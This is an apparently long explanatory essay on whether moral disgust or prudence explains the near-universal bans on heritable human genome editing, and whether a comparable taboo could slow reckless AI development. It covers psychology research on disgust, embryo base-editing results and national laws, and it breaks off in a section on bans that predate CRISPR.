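# Whether moral disgust can restrain dangerous technologies: human germline editing and the case of AI

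## The claim that disgust, not evidence of harm, stopped human germline editing

Human germline editing means deliberately changing the DNA in eggs, sperm, the cells that give rise to them, or early embryos. Scientists already do this in the laboratory, on donated embryos that nobody intends to implant. In heritable genome editing, a doctor uses an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and the child and its descendants carry the change. Almost every country with a policy on heritable editing forbids it. Seventy countries have laws against it, according to Hunt's July 2026 CNN report, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*.

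Writers disagree about what keeps the prohibition on human germline editing in place. Some credit moral disgust, meaning revulsion at an act or person that people judge to be wrong. Others credit prudence, because the procedure offers little benefit and can injure a child for life. The disagreement matters outside medicine because some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think that if revulsion could stop germline editing, it might stop advanced AI too.

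The argument appears in brief in a comment exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The exchange is part of the Forum's *AI Pause Debate*, a collection of posts from September 2023 on the costs and benefits of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI progress. The commenters were arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

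One commenter who was sceptical about pausing doubted that nations would ever agree to stop AGI research, because each would be giving up wealth and military power over dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated. The sceptic contrasted this with human genetic engineering, whose drawbacks are already known because researchers see frequent errors when they edit other mammals and everyone understands the harm birth defects cause. Another commenter disagreed, writing that "moral disgust of eugenics", not data on errors, prevents human genetic engineering. They argued that AGI could fall under a similar taboo if enough people felt fear and disgust at the idea of a "digital alien species" destroying all biological life.

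The sceptic replied that disgust cannot explain why several nations with different moral views all refuse to allow germline editing, but that the small benefits and the serious consequences of mistakes can. Another commenter, who linked to an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, defended the disgust explanation. This commenter argued that people everywhere share the psychological adaptations behind moral disgust, which is why nearly all cultures find murder and rape within the group disgusting. On this view, a worldwide consensus against a technology is unsurprising. The essay, Miller (2023), *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, lists "eugenicist" among the labels whose stigma AI researchers might come to share.

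The appeal to human nature answers the sceptic's objection about different moralities, but it does not show that disgust caused the refusal. People everywhere can feel disgust and recognise a bad bargain, so either could explain a shared refusal. The comparison with murder does not settle the question, because murder does obvious harm and its near-universal condemnation could stem from either disgust or that harm. Condemnation can also be universal without restraining people equally everywhere. As the sceptic pointed out, murder rates vary greatly between societies that all condemn it, and in some places the police take small bribes and ignore killings between gang members.

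### Eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited traits of a population by influencing who has children or which children they have. In the twentieth century governments pursued it by force. US states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them inmates of institutions for the disabled or mentally ill. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, and its doctors later killed disabled children and adults, many of them in gas chambers.

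The word "eugenics" still repels people, so much that some who favour genetic selection would rather avoid it. One forum post is titled *Use "Epilogenics" instead of "Eugenics" in most circumstances*, and a commenter there objects by recalling the gassing of disabled children. Another advocate keeps the word. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics* complains that most governments forbid incest between siblings yet do not even offer education to couples who are just as likely to pass on serious heritable conditions, and it attributes the difference to instinctive disgust. Neither post is evidence of what the wider public feels, but the incest example illustrates what we would expect if disgust were the explanation, which is that people would treat similar risks differently depending on which act produces them.

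The programmes that made eugenics infamous were coercive and run by states, whereas the usual case for embryo editing involves a couple who want to spare their child a fatal illness. Disgust at eugenics can therefore explain the present ban only if it extends to embryo editing. It might do so through enhancement, the altering of traits such as intelligence or appearance for reasons other than disease. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago whom Hunt interviewed, allows that it might be defensible to edit embryos to prevent Tay-Sachs, a neurological disease that kills young children, but she expects "slippage between treatment and enhancement".

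### How editing works, and how it goes wrong

Most cells in the body are somatic cells, such as those of the blood, liver or muscle. Somatic editing changes the patient and is not meant to affect anyone else. Doctors already use it. Hunt reports that US regulators approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease in 2023, and that in 2025 doctors used a newer editing method to treat a baby with a rare and dangerous genetic deficiency. Such patients can still pass the original mutation to their children. Germline cells carry DNA to the next generation. The African Academy of Sciences' *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) lists them as including eggs, sperm, any cells that give rise to these, the zygote (the single cell that results when a sperm fertilises an egg) and the cells of an early embryo. An edit to a zygote, or a mistake made while editing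 it, can end up in every cell of the resulting person.

The best-known editing tool is CRISPR-Cas9. According to the glossary of the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), it derives from a mechanism that gives bacteria some immunity to viruses. Scientists supply a strand of RNA that matches the gene they want to change. The RNA guides the enzyme Cas9 to that gene, and Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA. The edit happens as the cell rejoins the broken ends.

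Human embryos are bad at repairing DNA cut by CRISPR. Dieter Egli, a cell biologist at Columbia University, first tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years ago. The attempts mostly failed, and the embryos lost large sections of chromosomes or whole chromosomes as they grew, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

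Base editing avoids cutting both strands of DNA. The Harvard geneticist David Liu and colleagues developed it in 2016 by combining a CRISPR molecule with other compounds so that it would nick only one strand (Zimmer, 2026). Bower, Orsi and colleagues used base editing on human embryos in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (2026). In their version, an enzyme changes a single DNA letter from A to G, while a disabled form of Cas9 holds the enzyme in position and nicks one strand.

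Two kinds of error remain. An off-target edit changes a part of the genome that nobody meant to alter. In mosaicism, the cells of one embryo have different DNA, for instance because the edit took effect in only some of them.

Bower and colleagues used the editor to disable a gene called NANOG in human embryos to learn what it does in early development. They did not intend to start a pregnancy. Of 28 embryos, 12 reached the blastocyst stage at about six days, which is close to the usual rate in fertility clinics. The researchers took 46 small samples from these 12 and found the intended edit in 39. In 17 samples, both copies of the gene carried the edit; in the other 22, it was present in only one copy or in only some of the cells. Ten of the 12 blastocysts also had a change to a neighbouring DNA letter, which was harmless in this case. But the team found almost no editing at the ten off-target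 sites they checked in the blastocysts, and no missing chromosome material in the 23 samples they examined for it.

All of these samples came from the outer layer of the embryo, which later forms the placenta, and the team caution that such samples may not match the embryo as a whole. A fertility clinic could likewise test a few cells, find them correctly edited, and implant an embryo whose other cells were genetically different.

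Egli's group had a more mixed result in a study published in *Nature* in September 2026. They used base editing on three genes in fertilised eggs, one connected with cholesterol and two with haemoglobin. In some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the edit and development looked normal. But AZoLifeSciences reports that the editor also caused large chromosomal deletions, though less often than CRISPR had, and altered additional sites as the embryos grew, leaving them mosaic. High doses of some editors stopped development. Egli concludes that nobody can currently use the technique safely to help people with disease-causing mutations have healthy children.

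Evidence of harm is therefore plentiful. The *Heritable Human Genome Editing Report Summary* (2020) had already concluded that no one could reliably prevent unwanted changes at the target or elsewhere in the genome, or mosaic embryos. The remark about eugenics in the Forum exchange must therefore mean that governments would refuse even without such data. The timing gives this some support. According to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, most of the relevant law predates gene editing, so the legislators who wrote it had no error rates for CRISPR. But they may still have had a general fear of injuring children, which is a worry about harm that doesn't depend on laboratory figures.

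### The argument in five premises

The Forum comments leave several steps unstated. Written out in full, the case for a taboo on reckless AI development, meaning the building or release of AI systems by people who accept a serious risk of mass harm without adequate safeguards, runs as follows:

1. Nations with very different cultures refuse to permit heritable genome editing.
2. Moral disgust, chiefly at eugenics, causes them to refuse.
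3. The refusal holds under pressure, when the technique improves and people stand to gain from it.
4. Reckless AI development can provoke the same reaction.
5. That reaction would restrain the people who build AI.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the precedent of germline editing, and premises 4 and 5 apply it to AI. Someone who rejects premise 2 could still believe that an AI taboo will arise, but would have to argue for it without that precedent.

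Premise 1 is the easiest to check, since the evidence is legal texts and what happens to people who break them. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes a 2020 policy survey by Baylis and colleagues that covered 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. That figure is not a count of bans, because the documents range from statutes to guidelines without legal force. Nor does the lack of a policy mean that a country has rejected germline editing.

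Premise 2 is much harder to establish, because the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that motivate them. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the response from the organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong. They opposed clinical trials because the science was "too uncertain and the risks too great", and they added that it was time to define a responsible path towards such trials. People who considered the act unthinkable would be unlikely to plan for it. But the organisers were a committee of experts, and a parliament or the public may feel differently.

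A better test of premise 2 would be whether people still reject germline editing when they assume it is safe. Useful evidence would include surveys of people told to assume perfect safety, laws that rest on grounds other than risk, and comparisons between countries where revulsion is strong and countries where it is weak. Even opposition that remains when safety is assumed need not come from disgust. Zoloth, for example, also worries about a society in which the wealthy have curated children and the poor cannot compete, which is an objection about justice.

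Testing premise 3 requires a period in which refusing the technology means giving up something substantial, and such a period may only now be starting. While editing wrecked embryos, a government gave up very little by forbidding it. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years ago she thought the use of gene editing in human embryos was a "non-starter", but that the 2026 work restores the possibility of therapeutic use. "The cat's out of the bag," says another researcher in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Companies have also entered the field. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) profiles Origin Genomics in New York, whose chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade the world that the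 benefits outweigh the risks, although US law prohibits making babies this way. If prudence sustains the ban, support for it should weaken as error rates fall. If disgust sustains it, better editing should make little difference, and people should object to any weighing of benefits against risks, including Tie's.

Premise 4 requires evidence that people feel disgust at AI, rather than fear or irritation, and that they direct it at reckless development. Revulsion at AI pornography, for example, might do nothing to prevent the training of a dangerous model. Premise 5 requires cases in which stigma led researchers, investors or governments to give up something they badly wanted. The sceptic on the Forum expected AI's profits to weaken any such feeling. In the comments under his essay, Miller calls it "the open question" whether people can organise their stigmatising instincts on a global scale.

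## What moral disgust is, and how to tell it from fear and calculation

Whether disgust keeps heritable genome editing illegal depends partly on what counts as disgust. Psychologists disagree about this, though least about physical disgust, the rejection of whatever may contaminate the body. *Body, Psyche, and Culture* (Haidt, Rozin and colleagues, 1997) follows earlier work by Rozin and Fallon in defining disgust as revulsion at the thought of taking an offensive object into the mouth, "offensive" meaning that it can ruin good food by touching it. By this definition, disgust is more than a dislike of bad tastes. People will eat a potato that has touched a vegetable they dislike, but Americans refuse fried cockroach whatever it tastes like.

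Haidt and colleagues think disgust may have evolved because microbes and parasites spread by contact, so people who cared what an object had touched had an advantage. They are cautious about this explanation because small children put almost anything in their mouths and do not show the full response until they are about five to seven. Adults have to teach children much of what to find disgusting.

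### From bad food to bad acts

When Americans list things that disgust them, they mention rotten food, faeces, incest, surgery and corpses, but also racism, cruelty and people who abandon their elderly parents. Haidt and colleagues interviewed speakers of other languages to find out whether only English speakers group these things together. Most of the languages, including French, Russian, Hebrew, Japanese and Bengali, had a single word for both physical and moral disgust. On their account, evolution produced a system for rejecting food, and human societies then used it to reject people and conduct. Moral disgust in this sense is more than strong disapproval, because people who feel it treat the act or person as contaminating.

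The same researchers asked 20 students in Hiroshima and 24 in Chicago to describe three events that had disgusted them. Social and moral events made up 61 per cent of the answers in Hiroshima and 70 per cent in Chicago. The Americans wrote about senseless violence and racist attitudes, while the Japanese wrote about everyday frustrations, such as harsh criticism of their driving or failing an entrance exam. This only partly supports the Forum commenter's claim that the worldwide refusal of germline editing comes from psychology that all people share. People may share a capacity for moral disgust but direct it at different things, so something else would have to explain why so many governments directed it at the same medical procedure.

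### Disgust or anger

Some psychologists think that people who call an act "disgusting" are usually just angry about it. *Bodily-Moral Disgust*, by Russell and Giner-Sorolla, describes research by Nabi, who asked people to write about situations that had made them feel angry, disgusted or "grossed-out". The stories about disgust featured cheating and offensive behaviour, much like the stories about anger. Blood and vomit appeared more often in the stories about feeling "grossed-out".

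In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) gave each of 400 people one of 40 short stories and asked how it made them feel and how morally good or bad the main character's action was. Judgements of immorality correlated slightly more with anger (0.53) than with disgust (0.46). When the researchers held anger constant, the correlation with disgust fell to 0.22, which is weak. In a second study, 90 students read 22 stories and chose one emotion for each. They tended to choose disgust when a story contained possible sources of infection, such as saliva, blood or sex, and rarely chose it when a story was immoral but contained no such source.

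Studies of faces and brains have not settled whether moral disgust is the same emotion as physical disgust. Cognition and Culture's *In Bad Taste* reports that unfair treatment in an economic game activated the same facial muscle as bad tastes and contaminants. But Russell and Giner-Sorolla point out that this muscle also moves in anger and contempt. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 22 people and found that physical and moral disgust activated overlapping regions. They attribute the overlap to physically disgusting details in the moral stories, not to the wrongdoing.

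Russell and Giner-Sorolla take a middle position. They think people feel real disgust, separate from anger, when someone breaks a rule about what may be done with the body, such as the taboos on incest and cannibalism. In one study they describe, a young man either gives in to his boss's pressure to start a sexual relationship or has a consensual one with a 70-year-old colleague. Readers of both versions used words like "sickened". When the boss had violated the man's rights, the use of those words correlated mostly with the use of words for anger. When the man had only broken a rule about sex, it correlated much more closely with readers' choice of a disgusted face.

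Heritable editing involves embryos and reproduction, so on this view it could well provoke real disgust. But forced sterilisation violated people's rights, so much of what people feel about eugenics might be anger.

### Contagion and stigma

Disgust differs from anger most clearly in its link to contagion, the idea that a bad thing permanently taints whatever it touches, even if no physical trace remains. In a 1986 experiment reported in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff found that people no longer wanted a drink that had briefly touched a dead cockroach, even though the cockroach was sterile. According to *Head versus heart*, a later study of the same effect, people in such experiments often laugh at themselves or almost apologise because they can see that their reluctance is irrational.

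Wrongdoers seem to leave a similar taint. According to lecture slides by Rozin, students rated a laundered sweater 20 points lower than a new one on a 100-point scale if an ordinary man had worn it. The rating fell by 57 points if the wearer was a murderer, nearly as much as the 61-point drop for a man with tuberculosis.

However, people may refuse a murderer's sweater because they worry what others would think of them for wearing it. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2020), in *Reputation management as an alternative explanation for the “contagiousness” of immorality*, tested this by asking students to put on a Nazi armband and a jacket. Students could wear the armband on top of the jacket or hide it underneath, against their skin. Someone who feared contamination should have kept it off their skin. Among students who stayed in a private cubicle, 30 wore it on top and 8 underneath. Among those who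 then walked through a busy laboratory, 18 wore it on top and 25 underneath. Those who hid it said reputation mattered to them far more than contamination.

The students were trying to avoid stigma, the loss of standing that people and organisations suffer when they are linked to a condemned act. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla tested only one object, so contagion may still explain other cases. The distinction matters for whether disgust can restrain anyone, because a scientist who felt tainted by a forbidden experiment would avoid it even in secret, while one who feared for their reputation would avoid it only if colleagues might find out.

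### Fear, calculation and playing God

Fear also makes people keep their distance, but it is a response to danger. Haidt and colleagues note that cyanide and skydiving are dangerous but not disgusting, while eating slugs disgusts people for reasons that have little to do with health. Someone who is only afraid should relax once the danger has gone, but the example of the sterile cockroach suggests that a disgusted person may not.

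Anger drives people to confront an offender, while disgust makes them withdraw. Anger may also depend more on reasons. Russell and Giner-Sorolla argue that disgust at bodily violations depends little on whether the act did harm or had a justification, and that people who try to defend their disgust often just cite the feeling again. But *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes conflicting research, in which angrier people were less willing to accept mitigating circumstances for kicking or eating a pet dog, while disgust was not linked to that unwillingness.

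People who judge an act by calculating its consequences should care how large those consequences are. In *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026) asked 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania to judge harmful acts, such as starving a goat, and impure ones, such as having sex with a goat. Each act had a milder and a more severe version, for example doing it once or doing it frequently. Participants judged harmful acts more wrong when they were more severe, but severity mattered less for impure acts. If people judge germline editing as an impurity, they might object to one edited baby almost as strongly as to a thousand.

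Some objections to new technology look like disgust but may not involve it. In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) define playing God as taking on the role of a higher power to intervene in natural or human affairs. One group of Americans rated how much each of 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning, involved playing God. A second group tended to find the procedures rated higher less acceptable, and religious belief did not explain the link.

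In a further experiment, Waytz and Young described an established procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced them. Participants still judged the new procedure slightly less acceptable, at 5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale. This aversion is not the same as disgust, since their questionnaire covers humans overstepping their role, not revulsion or contamination. It also seems fairly easy to weaken. People who first wrote about a time when someone played God rated scientific procedures as more acceptable than did people who wrote about cooking a meal.

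Judging an act unnatural is also different from thinking that it plays God or feeling disgusted by it. Participants in a pilot study thought that a driver who emits carbon monoxide tampers with nature but does not play God, and that airline bosses who conspire to fix prices play God but do not tamper with nature. Rottman and Kelemen (2012) distinguish the belief that an act violates a natural order from the feeling that it is repulsive. Either could lead someone to condemn genetically modified crops, though psychologists still argue over how to measure disgust toward them. An opponent of germline editing could likewise believe that it violates a natural order without feeling revulsion.

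### When weighing a price offends

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money. A taboo trade-off puts a price on a sacred value. Suppose a couple ask a stranger how much he would pay for their child, then turn down his offer. The child is unharmed, but most people would think worse of the parents for asking.

A taboo is a shared rule against doing something, or even weighing it against its benefits. If heritable editing is taboo, a careful argument that its benefits exceed its risks could make opponents more hostile, because making the argument breaks the rule. But a taboo does not prove that people feel disgust, since breaking one, for example by making an indecent offer, can also make people angry.

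### From a feeling to a law

Before a private feeling such as moral disgust can close a laboratory, people have to discover that others share it and agree on a rule, which creates a taboo. They then have to penalise those who break the rule, for instance by refusing to hire or fund them, which creates stigma. Finally, legislators have to turn the rule into law, and officials have to enforce it.

The process can fail at any point. The feeling may fade before a rule forms. Russell and Giner-Sorolla describe a study in which disgust at physically revolting pictures weakened over time, although disgust at pictures of wrongs such as racism grew. A taboo may produce little stigma if people condemn an act but keep working with those who commit it. Stigma may also fall on people who have done no harm. In a study of 452 Chinese students, *The Association Between Disgust Sensitivity and Negative Attitudes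 Toward Homosexuality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that those who were more easily disgusted held more negative attitudes towards gay men and lesbians. Earlier research had found the same association elsewhere, yet the United States and Finland went on to recognise same-sex marriage.

Disgust can also follow a ban. A parliament may ban something on expert advice, and the public may learn to find it repellent afterwards. So if a country has both a ban and widespread disgust, the disgust may not have caused the ban.

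### Four signs of disgust

People cannot always say why they oppose something, so it helps to look at when they began to oppose it and what would change their minds. Four signs suggest that a refusal rests on disgust and not on costs and benefits:

1. The ban comes before anyone has data on errors.
2. People would keep the ban if the risk were zero.
3. The ban survives a rise in benefits or a fall in errors.
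4. The taint spreads to people and to related work.

Imagine that an engineer proposes to heat a town's swimming pool with spare heat from the crematorium. The council bans the scheme within a week, before anyone has checked the equipment for leaks. Most residents tell a pollster they would still want the ban if nothing except heat could ever reach the water. Fuel prices then double, so the scheme would save twice as much, but the council refuses to reconsider. The engineer's neighbours stop inviting him to dinner, and the council rejects his plan to heat the library with spare heat from a bakery.

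Each of these reactions can be explained without moral disgust. The council may have acted early because it wanted to wait for the tests. Residents may not believe the risk is zero, even when the pollster tells them to assume it is. A small saving may still be small when doubled, and councils often leave old rules alone out of inertia. The neighbours may think the engineer has poor judgement, or they may worry about being seen with him, like the students with the armband. The council may doubt that he can heat a library.

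The four signs are more persuasive together than separately, because it would take several of these explanations at once to account for all of them. They still would not prove disgust. Residents who believed that nobody should use the dead in this way without their consent could support an immediate ban, keep it even if the risk were zero, ignore the savings and shun the engineer without feeling any revulsion. Showing that disgust was responsible would also require evidence of the feeling itself, such as swimmers who knew the water was clean but still wanted to scrub themselves after getting out.

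## What the national bans say and what reasons they give

A ban that came before anyone had data on editing errors may have been driven by disgust. The timing is fairly easy to check because governments have published most of their rules on heritable editing, usually with a date. The wording of the rules also shows which reasons governments were willing to give in public, although other reasons may have mattered more to them.

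*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) counts 96 countries with relevant documents. Of these, 70 prohibit heritable editing outright, 5 prohibit it with possible exceptions, and none expressly permits it. Countries agree much less about embryo editing research, in which scientists edit embryos without intending a pregnancy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The table gives the counts for both.

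| Policy | Heritable editing | Embryo editing research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Expressly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy | 18 | 56 |

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, about 40 per cent of the world's countries. The consensus is therefore among governments that have addressed the question. Most of the world's governments either have no policy or were not surveyed.

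### How the survey counted bans

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues gathered 126 documents, including statutes, regulations, professional codes, guidelines and treaties. They judged from the wording of each whether it permitted heritable editing, prohibited it, prohibited it with exceptions or was unclear. Their *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020) reproduce the passages they relied on, so readers can check these judgements.

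National bans on heritable editing differ a great deal in force. In Greece, someone who modifies the genome of a fertilised egg can go to prison for up to 15 years. Russia is counted as prohibiting heritable editing because its health ministry called clinical use premature and said existing rules did not allow it. Belarus is counted because it bans all embryo research.

Levrier disputed the classification of France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied that he had cited only a report, unspecified debates in the French parliament and comments on social media. They said they had classified the texts as written, without guessing how courts might apply them or legislatures might change them.

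That is a reasonable way to count, but it limits what can be concluded from the count. The Mexican regulation in the tables allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve sterility problems, and the quoted passage doesn't mention genes. Japan's guidelines forbid researchers to transfer edited embryos to a uterus, but they apply to basic research. A lawyer could doubt that these documents amount to national bans on edited babies.

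Surveys also disagree about the United States. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes an earlier survey of 39 countries, which found that 25 had bans in legislation and another 4 had bans in guidelines. The survey treats the United States as having a moratorium instead of a ban, while Baylis and colleagues classify it as prohibiting heritable editing. The difference has little practical effect, because nobody can lawfully start a clinical trial there.

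### The treaty and the UNESCO declaration

The Oviedo Convention of 1997 is the only binding treaty that expressly forbids heritable editing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew it up. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Twenty-nine European countries have joined, but Tang (2023), in *Governance of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, notes that the treaty's reach is limited because only some members of the Council of Europe have ratified it. Germany and the United Kingdom are among the members that have not.

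Article 13 gives no reason for the ban, but the convention as a whole aims to protect human dignity, rights and welfare. Its official explanatory report describes a more specific fear, that people will alter the genome to produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. This is a fear of eugenics, although the drafters did not use the word.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its non-binding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in the same year. According to Tang, its purpose is to protect the identity and integrity of future generations from undue manipulation of the genome. The declaration condemns human reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity, but states only that germline interventions "could be".

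### Germany

Germany is a likely place to find disgust at eugenics. The science journalist Begley links the country's caution about medical technology to the Nazi eugenics programmes and medical experiments, and quotes the bioethicist George Annas as saying that Germany has been very reluctant to risk bringing eugenic practices back.

Section 5 of Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to artificially alter the genetic information of a human germline cell or to use an altered germ cell for fertilisation. Merkel (2016), in *Editing the genome of human embryos*, explains that scientists may still alter germ cells in the laboratory if they rule out using them for fertilisation. He also describes an unintended loophole in which a scientist could reprogramme an ordinary body cell into a stem cell, edit it, turn it into a sperm or egg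 and use that to start a pregnancy. Section 5 would not apply because the scientist would not have edited a germline cell.

The German government officially justified section 5 by the risk of experiments, not by dignity. Its 1989 bill argued that nobody could develop the technique without first trying it on human beings, and that failures could kill or badly deform children with no way of undoing the harm. DRZE's *Germline therapy*, from a German reference centre for bioethics, gives similar reasons for the ban. It lists unforeseeable effects on descendants, the number of embryos that research would use up, the prospect of unconscionable human experiments, and the danger that the technique would later be used for improper purposes. It also accepts that preventing disease may be a justifiable aim.

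Other arguments for the Act were closer to dignity. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group that follows genetic technology, legislators cited the constitutional right to life and argued that nobody should use human life, even at its earliest stage, purely for the benefit of others. This is an argument against experimenting on embryos, but it would not by itself rule out an edit meant to help the embryo that receives it.

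Germans also worried about eugenics at the time. A paper from the German parliament (Bundestag 1989) reproduces a resolution in which the European Parliament warned that genome analysis might lead to eugenic pressure, the selection of embryos and the exclusion of whole sections of the population. But that passage concerns genetic testing, and Germany now allows couples to test embryos when there is a high risk of severe hereditary disease.

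In 2019 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, called for an international moratorium on germline editing because the risks were incalculable. But DRZE reports that the council found no categorical reason to treat the germline as inviolable, and Begley reports that a large majority considered it legitimate to pursue germline editing as a way of reducing the risk of genetic disease. These findings suggest that revulsion at eugenics had not made editing unthinkable, even in a body where that view would be likely to appear. The German Ethics Council's *Press Release 03/2019* (2019) also asks for any assessment to consider dignity, naturalness and justice as well as risks and benefits.

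### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States blocks heritable editing through its budget. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve clinical trials of gene therapies, but a clause in the annual spending law forbids it to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats any such application as not received. The clause gives no reason, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

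Another clause in the same budget forbids federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. This reflects the long American argument about abortion and the moral status of embryos. That argument has not produced a general federal ban on the research, so scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

British law defines which embryos a clinic may use. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, prohibits anyone from placing an embryo in a woman if the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA of any of its cells has been altered. Regulations from 2015 exempt mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus. Scientists can obtain licences to edit embryos for research. The quoted sections give no moral reason for the restriction. The National Academies point out that Parliament could amend the Act again to permit heritable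 editing.

### China and South Africa

In 2003 the Chinese authorities issued ethical principles on embryonic stem cell research that allowed scientists to keep genetically modified embryos for up to 14 days but prohibited them from implanting any. Separate principles for fertility clinics, from the same year, prohibited staff from using a technology if there was evidence that it would seriously harm future generations. Both documents were guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce than laws. The court that convicted He Jiankui over the first gene-edited babies had to use Article 336 of the criminal law, which punishes practising medicine without a qualification.

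China closed this gap in March 2021, when an amendment took effect that made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The survey's tables omit this provision, so they understate China's current restrictions on creating edited babies.

South Africa may have moved in the opposite direction. Section 57 of its National Health Act prohibits the manipulation of genetic material in gametes, zygotes or embryos, but under a heading about reproductive cloning. The Act defines such cloning broadly, as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", which could cover editing. Baylis and colleagues leave this section unclassified. In 2024 new national research ethics guidelines set out conditions for research on heritable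 editing, and critics took them as permission to create edited babies. Guidelines cannot authorise something that a statute forbids, so they can permit heritable editing only if section 57 does not cover it. Wits University reported in 2026 that a national dialogue in Pretoria had discussed whether heritable editing could become ethically and socially acceptable, which suggests that the participants did not treat the subject as taboo.

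### The reasons in the texts

Many bans, including those in Canada, Australia and Argentina, forbid heritable changes without giving a reason. The next table sorts the reasons that governments and international bodies give, or that people raise in debates about the bans.

| Reason | Where it appears | If editing became safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Swiss constitution; general aims of the Oviedo Convention; UNESCO declaration, tentatively | The objection would remain |
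| Eugenics | Laws in France, Chile, Belgium, Italy and Tunisia; Indian and Iranian guidelines on enhancement | The objection would remain for enhancement, but not necessarily for preventing disease |
| Safety | German bill of 1989; Vatican instruction; Indian and Iranian guidelines on treatment; Russian ministry statement | The objection would mostly disappear |
| Consent | None of the bans discussed here; German debate about section 5 | The objection would remain |

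Switzerland's constitution links its ban most directly to dignity. It requires the federal government to protect human dignity, privacy and the family, and it bans interference with the genetic material of reproductive cells and embryos. Swiss voters approved the original version in 1992, so the ban had direct public support, although they were voting on more than editing. The same article also banned surrogate motherhood and embryo donation, according to a summary by the Schweizerischer Bundesrat, the Swiss government.

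Legislators who cite human dignity in a law may be expressing disgust, but we cannot tell from the word alone. Someone repelled by edited babies would probably find a clause about dignity easier to defend than one about feeling sick. A person can also believe on principle that parents should not design their children, without feeling any revulsion.

Some of the wording comes closer to the idea of contamination. Burundi's health law forbids genetic manipulation that would "denature the human species", and France's Civil Code forbids undermining the species' integrity. An Egyptian rule on fertility treatment requires doctors to observe the "purity of lineages", but it concerns whose sperm and eggs they may combine. The survey does not count Egypt among the countries that ban heritable editing.

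The bans commonly refer to eugenics, often in terms that allow medical uses. Belgium defines eugenic treatment as selecting or amplifying characteristics unrelated to disease. Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates are the five countries whose bans have possible exceptions, all for treatment or other medical purposes. Panama, for instance, punishes people who manipulate human genes for any purpose except to eliminate or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness.

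India's guidelines separate treatment from enhancement even more clearly. They prohibit germline therapy "under the present state of knowledge", which implies that the ban could be lifted as knowledge improves. But they call it unethical to engineer intelligence, memory or appearance, even if scientists identify the genes responsible. Iran's guidelines similarly forbid clinics to transfer edited embryos until the methods are safe, but prohibit enhancement and eugenics without mentioning safety.

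This partly supports the Forum commenter who credited disgust at eugenics. Governments do object to eugenics by name, and they sometimes object to enhancement regardless of safety. But when the aim is to prevent disease, the same governments often cite risk. Even the Vatican, in its 2008 instruction, first cites the danger to offspring and calls germline therapy illicit "in its current state". It then adds that editing an embryo requires in vitro fertilisation, which the Catholic Church opposes anyway.

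Consent is surprisingly absent from the bans. Merkel lists it among the common objections in Germany, since nobody can ask future people whether they want an altered genome, but he rejects the argument. In his view, an intervention made long before someone is conceived does not require their consent if it lets them be born healthy instead of severely impaired, and later descendants have no claim to inherit the impaired genome. Legislators may also have found the objection weak, or they may not have considered consent.

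### Bans that came before CRISPR

Germany passed its ban in 1990, Australia in 2002, and Canada and New Zealand in 2004, all before scientists developed CRISPR into a tool for editing genomes in 2012 and 2013. Germany's Justice Ministry had published a draft embryo protection law in 1986, and a Bundestag paper shows that the draft included a ban on altering germline cells.

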